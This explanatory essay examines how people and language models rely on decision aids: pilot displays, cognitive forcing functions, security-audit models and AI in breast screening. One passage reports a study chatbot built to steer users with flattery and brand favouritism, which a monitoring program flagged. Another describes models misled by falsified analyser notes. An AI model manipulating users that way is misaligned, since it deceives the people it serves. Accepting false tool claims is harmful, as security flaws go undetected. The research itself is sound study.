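Pilots handled icing better with either display than with none when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no display, especially if they were using the command display.

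A likely reason is that a status display gives the pilot a chance to notice the mistake before choosing a response. If it reports ice on the tail, the pilot can check whether the aircraft feels that way. A command to change the pitch or the power doesn't prompt this check, and the pilot may not know which diagnosis it is based on. Even so, seeing the diagnosis did not protect pilots from the status display's mistakes.

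This drawback must be weighed against the time a command saves. A pilot dealing with ice has much less time than a technologist testing a blood sample, and a pilot who first has to work out what to do from a correct diagnosis may act too late. Critiques would be even less suitable here, because they can appear only after the pilot has proposed or done something.

### Evidence, questions and no recommendation

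Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should find the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them. They expected this to keep pilots involved, since choosing would require looking at the weather. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the suggested routes and overlook a better one.

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more general approach of this kind, called "evaluative AI". The aid lists the evidence for and against each option the user is considering, instead of recommending one and explaining why. For the storm, it might list the tailwinds as evidence for the northern route and the longer flight as evidence against the southern one. Unlike a critic, it provides this evidence whether or not the user has made a mistake.

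The lists should help pilots who reject one option for a single flaw and then accept another by default, because they would see the flaws of both, but only if the aid has information about those flaws. The program in Case 3 would have had no entry for the chance that the forecast was wrong, so its list for the eastern route would have looked too favourable. The lists are also not independent, since one system selects all the evidence. And a user in a hurry can count the points on each side and treat the longer list as a recommendation.

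A further step is an aid that makes no recommendation at all. For a pilot who may have to divert, it could track which airports are within reach and how the weather there is changing, and leave the choice to the pilot. The sketching version was an early example. Its results in Case 2 suggest a risk that people who have to assemble the answer themselves will leave out something important, as three pilots did with the winds.

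"Reflection machines" question the user about a decision. For example, a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis might have to say which symptom it fails to explain. The program doesn't need the right answer to ask this, so the question could be useful even where a critic would find nothing to object to. But a critic interrupts only when it finds a problem, while a question that appears in every case takes time even when the doctor was right, and it can become as routine as the word "Verify" on Skitka's display.

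Designers are now applying similar ideas to language models. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) presents a tool meant to help people examine assumptions and evidence when they use a language model to make decisions. In a preliminary study, five professional decision-makers had trouble with outputs that were too long, lacked grounding in evidence and left assumptions unstated. They also spent a long time conveying their goals to the model.

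A study like this, with five people, can identify problems with existing tools but can't show that a new design prevents errors. The participants' complaints also conflict, because adding evidence and assumptions to an answer gives people more to read, and they already found the outputs overwhelming.

### The work that remains

The main drawback of a critic is that it doesn't save the user labour. The aid in the Berlin group's simulated plant made operators faster as well as more accurate, but a technologist using AIDA still has to interpret every reaction and then deal with the program's objections. The flight-planning experiment suggests how laborious this can be. In Case 3, two of the pilots who sketched made six attempts each before settling on a route, and another chose one that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

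Suppose, for illustration, that a technologist needs 15 minutes to interpret a panel and 5 minutes to review an answer that a program has worked out. Using the program as a critic then takes 10 minutes more per case. If this prevents one misidentification in every 350 cases, preventing each one takes 58 hours of extra work. A hospital might well accept that to avoid a transfusion that could kill a patient. If critiquing prevented only one in every 35,000 cases, each would take 5,800 hours, which the technologists could probably put to better use.

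The calculation leaves out the benefit to technologists' skill. Interpreting every panel keeps them in practice for the cases the program can't handle, and they may lose that practice if they only approve answers. This benefit is hard to quantify, and it would matter most in a laboratory where unusual cases are common. Where nearly all cases are routine, a blood bank could let the program solve the easy ones and use it to critique technologists' work on the rest, provided it can reliably tell which cases are easy.

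## Making people think before they accept AI advice

Technologists who used AIDA had to think for themselves because the program gave them no answer to copy. Designers of other systems often want to keep the AI's answer but still make people think before they accept it. They use cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that interrupt quick acceptance, such as requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. In the 2021 experiment that brought the idea into research on AI advice, these steps cut the share of people who repeated the AI's mistake from 64% to 48%, but people's answers were no more accurate overall.

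The idea comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors result from biased reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. A doctor may have to go through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before making a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies in which steps like these improved diagnosis more than training did. In Skitka's cockpit study, training helped and showing the word "Verify" beside a message had no detectable effect, but unlike the medical steps, the word didn't interrupt anyone.

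### Taking the carbohydrates out of a meal

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and analysed the answers of 199. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They made both choices from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would find the ingredient 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time.

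The researchers simulated the AI so that they could decide when it failed. It was right on three quarters of the questions. On the others, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which had little. For example, on a plate of rice, chicken and carrots, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful reader could notice that the rice was missing.

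Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs worked like this:

- People chose their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In earlier research, people had decided better when they saw a recommendation after making their own decision.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The researchers expected them to form an answer in the meantime.
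- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it. Unrequested advice can provoke resistance, and the researchers expected people to pay more attention to advice they had asked for.

Another group had no AI. Everyone tried two of the arrangements and answered 12 scored questions with each. In the arrangements with AI, the advice was wrong on 3 of the 12 questions.

| Share correct | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
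|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Whole swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Whole swap, AI right (implied) | 17% | 46% | 41% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design repeated its mistake less often and found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the advice immediately. In both groups, about a quarter of answers were mistakes other than the AI's.

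However, the two groups scored almost the same over all questions. Buçinca and colleagues don't give separate results for the questions the AI got right, but their averages imply the figures in the table, to within about a point. Forcing seems to have lowered scores on these questions by about 5 points. That difference may be due to chance, since nobody tested it and the averages have margins of several points. But it would explain why a large improvement on a quarter of the questions left the total almost unchanged.

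### How often the AI has to be wrong

For finding the ingredient, forcing people to think first raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those figures held for other AIs, forcing would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than 21% of the time. For the whole swap, accuracy rose by 6 points when the AI was wrong and fell by nearly 5 when it was right, so the AI would have to be wrong more than 44% of the time for forcing to improve overall accuracy.

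Few people would use an AI that bad for anything important. With an AI that is wrong once in 100 cases, the same forcing step would lead people to correct about 2 more mistakes per 1,000 cases but reject about 50 more correct answers. It would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did more than 26 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. People might second-guess a very good AI less often and so reject fewer correct answers, but they might also correct fewer of its mistakes.

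Both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time, since it found the right ingredient on 75% of the questions. Forcing people to think first therefore reduced one kind of error but didn't make them a useful check on the AI.

### More thought, but no new evidence

The forcing designs required more thought but added no new evidence, since people using them had the same photograph, suggestion and explanation as people who saw the advice immediately. Such designs can help a user catch an error only if the user already has the evidence against the advice and knows enough to recognise it.

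The results without AI set a rough upper limit on what extra thought could achieve. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Seeing the advice immediately reduced this to 8%, and forcing raised it to 27%, recovering 19 of the 41 points lost. For the whole swap, forcing recovered 6 of 15 points. If users of another AI could spot only 10% of its mistakes on their own, they would still miss 95% of the mistakes with a forcing step that restored half of this ability.

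This limit matters a lot for operators of automated aids. A pilot who thinks about a fire message for thirty seconds won't discover that the probe that triggered it has failed, but might by checking a gauge that has its own probe.

A null result from psychiatry fits this account. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, tested three forcing steps with 373 people who judged a patient's risk of violence using an AI's recommendation. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, none of the three reduced the bias that the recommendations introduced. One possible explanation is that thinking harder about a patient may not reveal anything that would expose a biased recommendation, whereas people can see the rice when they look at a meal again. A single null result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

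An experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues comes closer to separating the effects of thought and evidence. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used "dark patterns", such as flattery and favouring certain brands, to steer their choices. For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected one of these tactics. Half of those who received warnings also had to write a response.

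People without help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who received only the warnings followed significantly fewer, 53.7%. Those who also had to respond followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. Two more groups learned about the tactics before the conversation, one of them with a forcing step, and neither did significantly better than the group without help.

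The warning gave participants new evidence from a source outside the chatbot, while the written response only required them to think more about it. With about 30 people per group, the experiment can't establish that the written response did harm, but it gives designers little reason to add one. The warnings may have worked by making people warier in general, because 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

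### Leaving part of the explanation out

Designers can also force thought by withholding part of an explanation, so that users have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this in two studies, reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

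Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation. Full explanations reduced it further, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of the result. This fits poorly with the theory behind the design, because people who saw full explanations had less to work out for themselves and yet relied less on wrong answers.

A likely reason is that complete information made these suggestions easy to check. Anyone can add up the lengths along two paths and compare the totals, and a fluent reader can usually recognise a misspelling. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people who saw a full explanation found the right ingredient only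 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. To find it, they had to notice that an ingredient was missing from a list, which is harder than checking something that is there.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Before writing a document or analysing data, language models now often show a plan of the steps they will take. The plan can help the user catch a misunderstanding early, but a plausible plan is as easy to accept without checking as a plausible answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested steps that force users to think before accepting such plans, with 214 people who did writing tasks, some with long source material such as a set of product reviews.

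Participants received a plan and a draft from the AI. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions, another had to work out how the result would change if the AI altered a key step, and a third had to do both. For example, if the plan was to summarise the most common complaints in a set of reviews, a question about assumptions might ask whether the most common complaints are also the most serious.

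The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without a detectable increase in mental effort. Combining them with the "what if" questions brought no clear advantage and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless considered the "what if" questions more helpful, which suggests that designers shouldn't choose a forcing step based on which one users find helpful.

The questions about assumptions probably helped because they tell the user where to look for a mistake. A user can check an assumption against the original request, but imagining a different plan doesn't show whether the present one is right. The finding on mental effort is less certain. If the four groups were equal in size, an increase had to be more than about half a standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

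None of the three designs in the 2021 meal experiment required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment that way. People could have answered first, waited or clicked a button without looking for a mistake. The questions about assumptions are therefore a more specific demand than any in that experiment.

Another way to ask something specific is to turn the AI's assessment into a question. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which questions helped people judge an argument better than explanations did. This method resembles the "reflection machines" that question a doctor about a diagnosis, but here the AI has to select the right question.

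### People who enjoy effortful thought

A forcing step gives people a chance to think, but they may not take it. Buçinca and colleagues therefore asked participants four questions about their "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of whole swaps that participants got right from 2% to 11% among the half who most enjoyed thinking. Among the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant change. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly benefits people who already enjoy thinking, and warned that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

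The evidence for this is weak. A significant improvement in one group and a non-significant one in another doesn't show that the improvements differ. The gap between 9 and 3 points is small enough, given its uncertainty, that it could easily be due to chance. For the ingredient alone, both halves improved significantly, the high half by 21 points and the low half by 17.

People who enjoyed thinking were also no less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. When people saw the advice immediately, the half who enjoyed thinking more chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half, who more often made a different mistake. The half who enjoyed thinking more were much more accurate overall, so they may have followed the AI more closely, whether it was right or wrong.

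Later work further supports the idea that need for cognition matters. In the psychiatric experiment, forcing failed most clearly among people with a low need for cognition. Researchers at Beijing Normal University found a similar effect in a larger experiment with ChatGPT's answers, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

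Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that when people could choose whether to see an AI's advice, those with a high need for cognition asked for it more than twice as readily as those with a low need, who seldom asked. If a designer offers advice only on request to encourage thought, people with a low need for cognition will often go without it, which protects them from the AI's mistakes but also deprives them of its correct answers.

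### Dislike and delay

In *To Trust or to Think*, the direct comparison between forcing designs and immediate advice only weakly supports the abstract's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5). With these designs, they trusted the AI and liked the system slightly less, but neither difference was significant. They also found the task no more demanding, even though those who had to answer first did it unaided before receiving any help.

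The claim of a trade-off depends mostly on correlations. People who trusted and liked a system less did better when the AI was wrong. But someone who notices that the AI has made a mistake will reject its advice and then trust it less, so low trust may be a result of catching mistakes. People would then rate a system higher if its mistakes were harder to notice, even if it made just as many.

People who enjoyed thinking rated the forcing designs significantly worse for trust, preference and complexity, while ratings from the half with a lower need for cognition hardly changed. This was surprising, since people who enjoy effort might be expected to mind it less. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter steps to people with a low need for cognition, who may need them more and seem to mind them less.

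People's dislike of a system probably matters more outside an experiment, where they can stop using it. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in medicine or law to accept some friction, but expects consumers to abandon systems that demand effort, no matter how much it would improve their decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues did not measure time, but their waiting design delayed the advice by at least 30 seconds per question. If it performed like the average forcing design, people answering 100 questions would wait at least 50 minutes and correct nearly 5 more of the AI's 25 mistakes. That is more than 10 minutes for each correction, without counting any right answers lost.

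With a deadline, a delay can also reduce the number of decisions people make. Suppose someone has 10 minutes for 20 cases and, with immediate advice, spends 30 seconds on each. Adding a 30-second wait leaves time for only 10 cases. At the accuracy of the meal experiment, they would get about 6 cases right instead of 11. Letting people answer first wastes less time if they already know the answer, and pressing a button takes almost no time, so a fixed wait is probably the worst choice under time pressure.

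Time pressure also affects who needs the step. Swaroop and colleagues, whose work Ghosh and colleagues summarise, identified a group of "over-reliers", who put in less effort with an AI's support and felt that they had less choice. They have the most to gain from an interruption, but in an emergency they don't have time for a long one. Buçinca and colleagues list time pressure among the conditions that should decide which form of AI support a person receives.

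The timing of an interruption matters as well as its length. In a brain-imaging experiment by Jenkins and colleagues (2016), which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people ignored more warnings when they interrupted another task than when they appeared at a quieter moment. Users also get used to warnings they see repeatedly. These findings come from computer security, but a forcing step that appears with every piece of advice would probably face the same problem.

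### Forcing only where it is likely to help

A designer can reserve a forcing step, such as a required check, for the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and marks 100 cases as uncertain, including 30 of the 50 it gets wrong. At the rates found in the meal experiment, using the step in every case would correct about 10 more mistakes but turn about 48 right answers into wrong ones. Using it only in the uncertain cases would correct about 6 more mistakes and turn 3 or 4 right answers into wrong ones. If the step were a 30-second wait, the waits would total 50 minutes instead of more than 8 hours.

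Telling people that the AI is uncertain may not be enough to make them think before they accept its advice. In the meal experiment, the version that gave the AI's confidence did not differ significantly from the one with only an explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to choose the form of support for each decision. They first recorded how 142 people made decisions about exercise prescriptions with four types of support, assigned at random. These included a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation without a recommendation, and advice on request. The algorithm then learned from these records which type was most likely to lead to a right answer, given how certain the AI was, how much the person seemed to know about the problem, and how much they enjoyed thinking. Because it learned from stored data, the researchers could inspect its choices before anyone used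 it.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who received support chosen in this way were significantly more accurate than those who received any other kind. They also did better than either people or the AI alone, which the human-AI combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues usually did not. This is much better evidence for adapting the support than for any single forcing step, because participants in the meal experiment gained nothing overall.

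The researchers also trained a version to improve people's own skill, which they measured with questions people answered without AI. This version taught people more than the one trained for accuracy did, but only in the first experiment and only among people with a low need for cognition. People's accuracy with the AI was easier to improve than their learning.

An adaptive system, however, needs many past decisions with known answers, including enough of the AI's mistakes to learn when the AI tends to be wrong. A hospital or control room with a very reliable aid may have few recorded mistakes. Like any selective check, the system will also miss mistakes that the AI makes with confidence.

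### Is it only a matter of paying attention?

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2022) wrote in a blog post that research on forcing functions tends to disappoint her. If interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, she argued, perhaps they weren't deliberating in the first place. She thinks the harder problem is people who deliberate but start from mistaken beliefs. She also warned that a simple story about a small nudge with a big effect can hide the different reasons people are thoughtless.

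Her suspicion fits the meal experiment well. Participants received $2.50 however well they did, and only the best performer in each of three batches got a $3 bonus, so most had little to gain from careful work. The researchers removed 49 people who repeatedly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate. Forcing may have helped mainly by getting people who were clicking through the task to pay attention. An already attentive radiologist or pilot might benefit much less, though the professional pilots who shut down engines because of false fire messages show that expertise doesn't always prevent hasty decisions.

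Readers of Hullman's post defended interruptions. One replied that they only sound easy, and recalled driving to work for 45 minutes without paying attention. People seldom interrupt themselves, so something in the environment may have to do it. Another reader called stopping to think a reasonable first step that is almost certainly not enough. A commenter also pointed out that some disinformation works by appealing to people's wish to be rational, so asking them to think would not protect them from it.

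Hullman conceded that a simple interruption may have a large effect compared with the alternatives. A follow-up comment, evidently also hers, proposed using forcing functions as a baseline. Researchers could use a plain pause to see how much people gain just by paying attention, then measure whether a more elaborate design adds anything.

The meal experiment allows a rough version of this test, since the 30-second wait is close to a plain pause. The other two forcing designs did not do significantly better than the wait. But only about 44 people used each design, and each saw just three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more.

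### Similar steps for language models

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) makes a similar comparison with language models in the role of the user. Software companies can have a language model search code for security flaws with the help of a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao gave models notes from such a tool and falsified some of them, either by reporting a safety check that the code lacked or by reporting that an existing check was missing.

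False reassurance lowered accuracy more than false alarms did. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions when it had true notes about them, but only 64% when the notes wrongly listed the missing check as present. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, because the models usually looked for the check and found it.

Liu and Gao then tried the equivalent of answering first, having the model judge the code without the notes and then reconsider its verdict with them. In a preliminary test with false reassurances, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy only from 59% to about 64%. Accuracy rose to 72% when the model had to compare each claim in the notes with the code in a separate run before the audit, which then included a list of the claims that the code contradicted.

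The separate check also worked on functions that the researchers had not used to develop it, raising accuracy from 54% to 66%. With another model, qwen-plus, the improvement was smaller, from 78% to 84%, and not significant. An instruction to treat reassurances as unverified claims had looked even better at first, raising accuracy from 64% to 82%, but on new functions accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. This weaker result is a reason for caution about answering first too, which Liu and Gao tried only in the preliminary test and with one model.

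The separate check gave the model no new evidence, because it already had the code. Even printing the contradicting line of code beside a false note had made no difference. But when deepseek-chat had to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances. It could catch most of them but needed a specific comparison to make, much as the people in the experiment on AI plans did better with questions about assumptions.

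The check doubles the number of model runs, although the additional runs are short. It also works only for claims that can be tested against the available code. For example, a model given only one function could not test a note's false claim that another part of the program had already checked a value.

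## Breast screening with two readers, or with one reader and AI

Most European breast-screening programmes have two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which provides new evidence that thinking longer about an AI's advice does not. The second reader catches some cancers that the first one misses, but doubles the amount of reading. In the Swedish MASAI trial, two people read only the tenth of examinations that an AI rated as riskiest, and one person read the rest with AI support. This cut the reading by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers than pairs of readers without AI.

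### What a second reader adds

In double reading, two readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group discussion usually settles it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes double reading as the European standard, while a single reader is the norm in the United States. The second opinion comes whether or not the first reader has doubts, so it doesn't depend on the first reader's diligence.

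*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what the second reader contributed in 99,013 Dutch examinations. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see the first readers' decisions, found another 82, but they also recalled 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer. Second reading therefore found one more cancer for about every 1,200 examinations, with six or seven false alarms for each additional cancer.

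A Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that went to the radiologists for reading the images. If both readers cost the same, the second readings cost less than about €4,000 per additional cancer, not counting the tests for women with false alarms. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. If readers settle disagreements jointly instead, they prevent some false alarms but may dismiss a cancer that one of them had noticed.

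A shortage of readers is harder to solve. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and the shortfall may reach 40% by 2028, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

### Why two readers miss the same cancers

Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%. More generally, the share that both miss is

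*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each reader's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the readers always miss the same cancers. With a correlation of 0.5, both readers miss 12%. Out of 1,000 cancers, the first reader misses 200, and the second finds 160 of those if the errors are independent but only 80 if the correlation is 0.5. The second reading takes as long as before and prevents half as many errors.

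The Dutch results imply a correlation close to this. Another 162 cancers were diagnosed in the two years after screening, and the staff who took the X-rays spotted 6 that both radiologists had missed, bringing the total to 866. The first readers missed 250 of these, or 29%. If the second readers were equally good and their errors were independent, both would have missed about 72. They actually missed 168, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.54.

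These readers could not have copied each other. They missed the same cancers because they were looking at the same images, in which some tumours were faint and others had probably not yet appeared. Hiding the first reader's decision prevents it from influencing the second reader, but both still base their judgements on the same images.

Second readers are also more likely to agree with the first decision if they can see it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the screening of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When both readers recall a woman, she usually goes straight to further tests, without the joint review that might have spared her those tests. First readers recalled about 5% of women, so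 roughly 3 women in every 1,000 screened may have missed the review because the second reader could see the first decision.

Second readers didn't defer to an all-clear in the same way. Among women attending their first screening whom the first reader had not recalled, second readers recalled 2.3%, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. Readers expect an all-clear for about 95% of women, so they learn little from seeing one.

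Hiding the first reader's decision from the second was associated with slightly fewer recalls overall (3.96% compared with 4.16%) and no clear difference in cancers found. But the first readers also recalled fewer women where their decisions were hidden, which can't be an effect of the hiding. The screening centres probably differed in other ways too.

### Computer marks before modern AI

Earlier computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked suspicious spots on a mammogram and left the reader to interpret them. In a 2003 test, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without such marks. The cases included 31 mammograms that had been passed as normal, although the women later developed cancer. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that the marks raised the share of cancers identified from 32% to 42% and the share of healthy women recalled from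 17% to 24%.

This tradeoff looks reasonable in the test, where about one case in four was a cancer. In ordinary screening, perhaps 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the same changes would produce about 100 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. The real ratio would probably be lower, because radiologists recall far fewer women in practice than in a test like this. Still, the program had marked 82% of the cases without cancer, so a mark was very weak evidence of cancer.

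The British trial CADET II compared one reader using computer-aided detection (CAD) with two readers. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* reports that nearly all the women had their mammograms read both ways. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a review of such studies, gives the results for 28,204 women. The single reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and the two readers found 7.06, but the single reader recalled more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

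The two arrangements found almost the same number of cancers. Of the 227 cancers that at least one of them found, both found 170, and each found 28 or 29 that the other missed. Switching from one arrangement to the other can therefore greatly change which women benefit, even if the total stays the same. Using both would have found about 14% more cancers than either did alone.

### How marks change a reader's decisions

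*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports that CAD in breast screening reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others. Studies that looked only at averages had found CAD either helpful or useless. Some readers who said they distrusted CAD also made more errors with it, so complacency can't fully explain the increase.

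Alberdi and colleagues propose several other ways a reader could miss a cancer. Checking many false marks takes time the reader could have spent searching the rest of the picture. A correct mark among a cluster of obviously false ones looks false too. Readers also know that a programme can recall only so many women. If the marks lead them to recall more, they may become less willing to recall women as a precaution for unmarked spots.

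This last possibility is a problem for designs that make people answer before they see the advice. A reader who knows that marks are coming may let a borderline spot pass at first and wait to see whether the computer marks it. The logged first decision would then look independent but be less cautious than the reader's normal judgement. Recording the decision also takes time, which could make a hurried search worse.

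*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested computer suggestions that gave a rating instead of marking a spot. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks, after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

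| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm compared with working alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. But even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

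In a smaller experiment described by Sánchez, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI marks while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them. These readers apparently looked less hard when the AI left no mark, whereas English second readers had not deferred to a colleague's all-clear.

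In the earlier example, an AI and a reader each miss 200 of 1,000 cancers, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A reader who works separately finds 80 of the AI's 200 misses. If seeing the AI's marks first lowers that number by the same proportion as in the eye-tracking experiment, the reader finds only 44. The number of cancers that both miss then rises from 120 to 156, and the correlation rises to about 0.73. The pair still does better than the reader alone, who would miss 200, as long as the reader accepts the AI's correct marks. Readers can therefore find more cancers overall with AI but fewer of the ones that the AI misses.

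### Sorting women by risk: the MASAI trial

The AI systems that followed CAD are much more accurate and perform about as well as an average breast radiologist. They also rate the whole examination, so a programme can use the rating to decide how many people should read it. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to either this kind of screening or two readers without AI.

*Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial's registry entry, sets out the procedure. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The readers saw the scores and the AI's marks. They had to recall the women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They decided for themselves whether to recall anyone else.

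| Result | One or two readers with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 women) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False alarms (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures come from Sánchez's account of the trial's three analyses. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were not recalled.

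Because the design assigns one reader to nine tenths of the examinations and two to the rest, screening 1,000 women takes 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a reduction of 45%. The trial measured a reduction of 44%, but it counted readings and consensus meetings rather than minutes, so the time saved would be smaller if the AI's marks slowed the readers down.

The difference in cancers found is too large to be explained by chance (p = 0.0021). The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The researchers had decided in advance that the trial would succeed if the AI group had at most 20% more interval cancers. The margin of error ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its target but doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

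Taken together, the two results also call for some caution, because the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The combined totals are about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal, so the group without AI probably still had about 1.2 undetected cancers per 1,000 women after two years.

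Some of those cancers will turn up at the next screening, when they may be harder to treat. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and finding them only exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, which fits either outcome. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

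### Other programmes, and AI without a reader

Trials and programmes elsewhere have also reported gains. The Korean and Swedish figures below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, and the German and Danish ones from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

| Study | Basis of the comparison | Cancers per 1,000 with AI | Cancers per 1,000 without AI |
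|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Random assignment | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| AI-STREAM, Korea | Prospective study with a single reader | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Ordinary use, 463,094 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Danish programme | Before and after AI | 8.2 | 7.0 |

Recalls hardly changed in Korea and Germany. In Denmark they fell by about a fifth, and reading work fell by a third. These comparisons are weaker than MASAI's because, for example, new equipment or a different mix of women could explain part of a before-and-after difference. The Korean study is also useful because its readers worked alone both with and without AI, so AI helped there without replacing a reader.

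*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Neither difference was statistically clear, but both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

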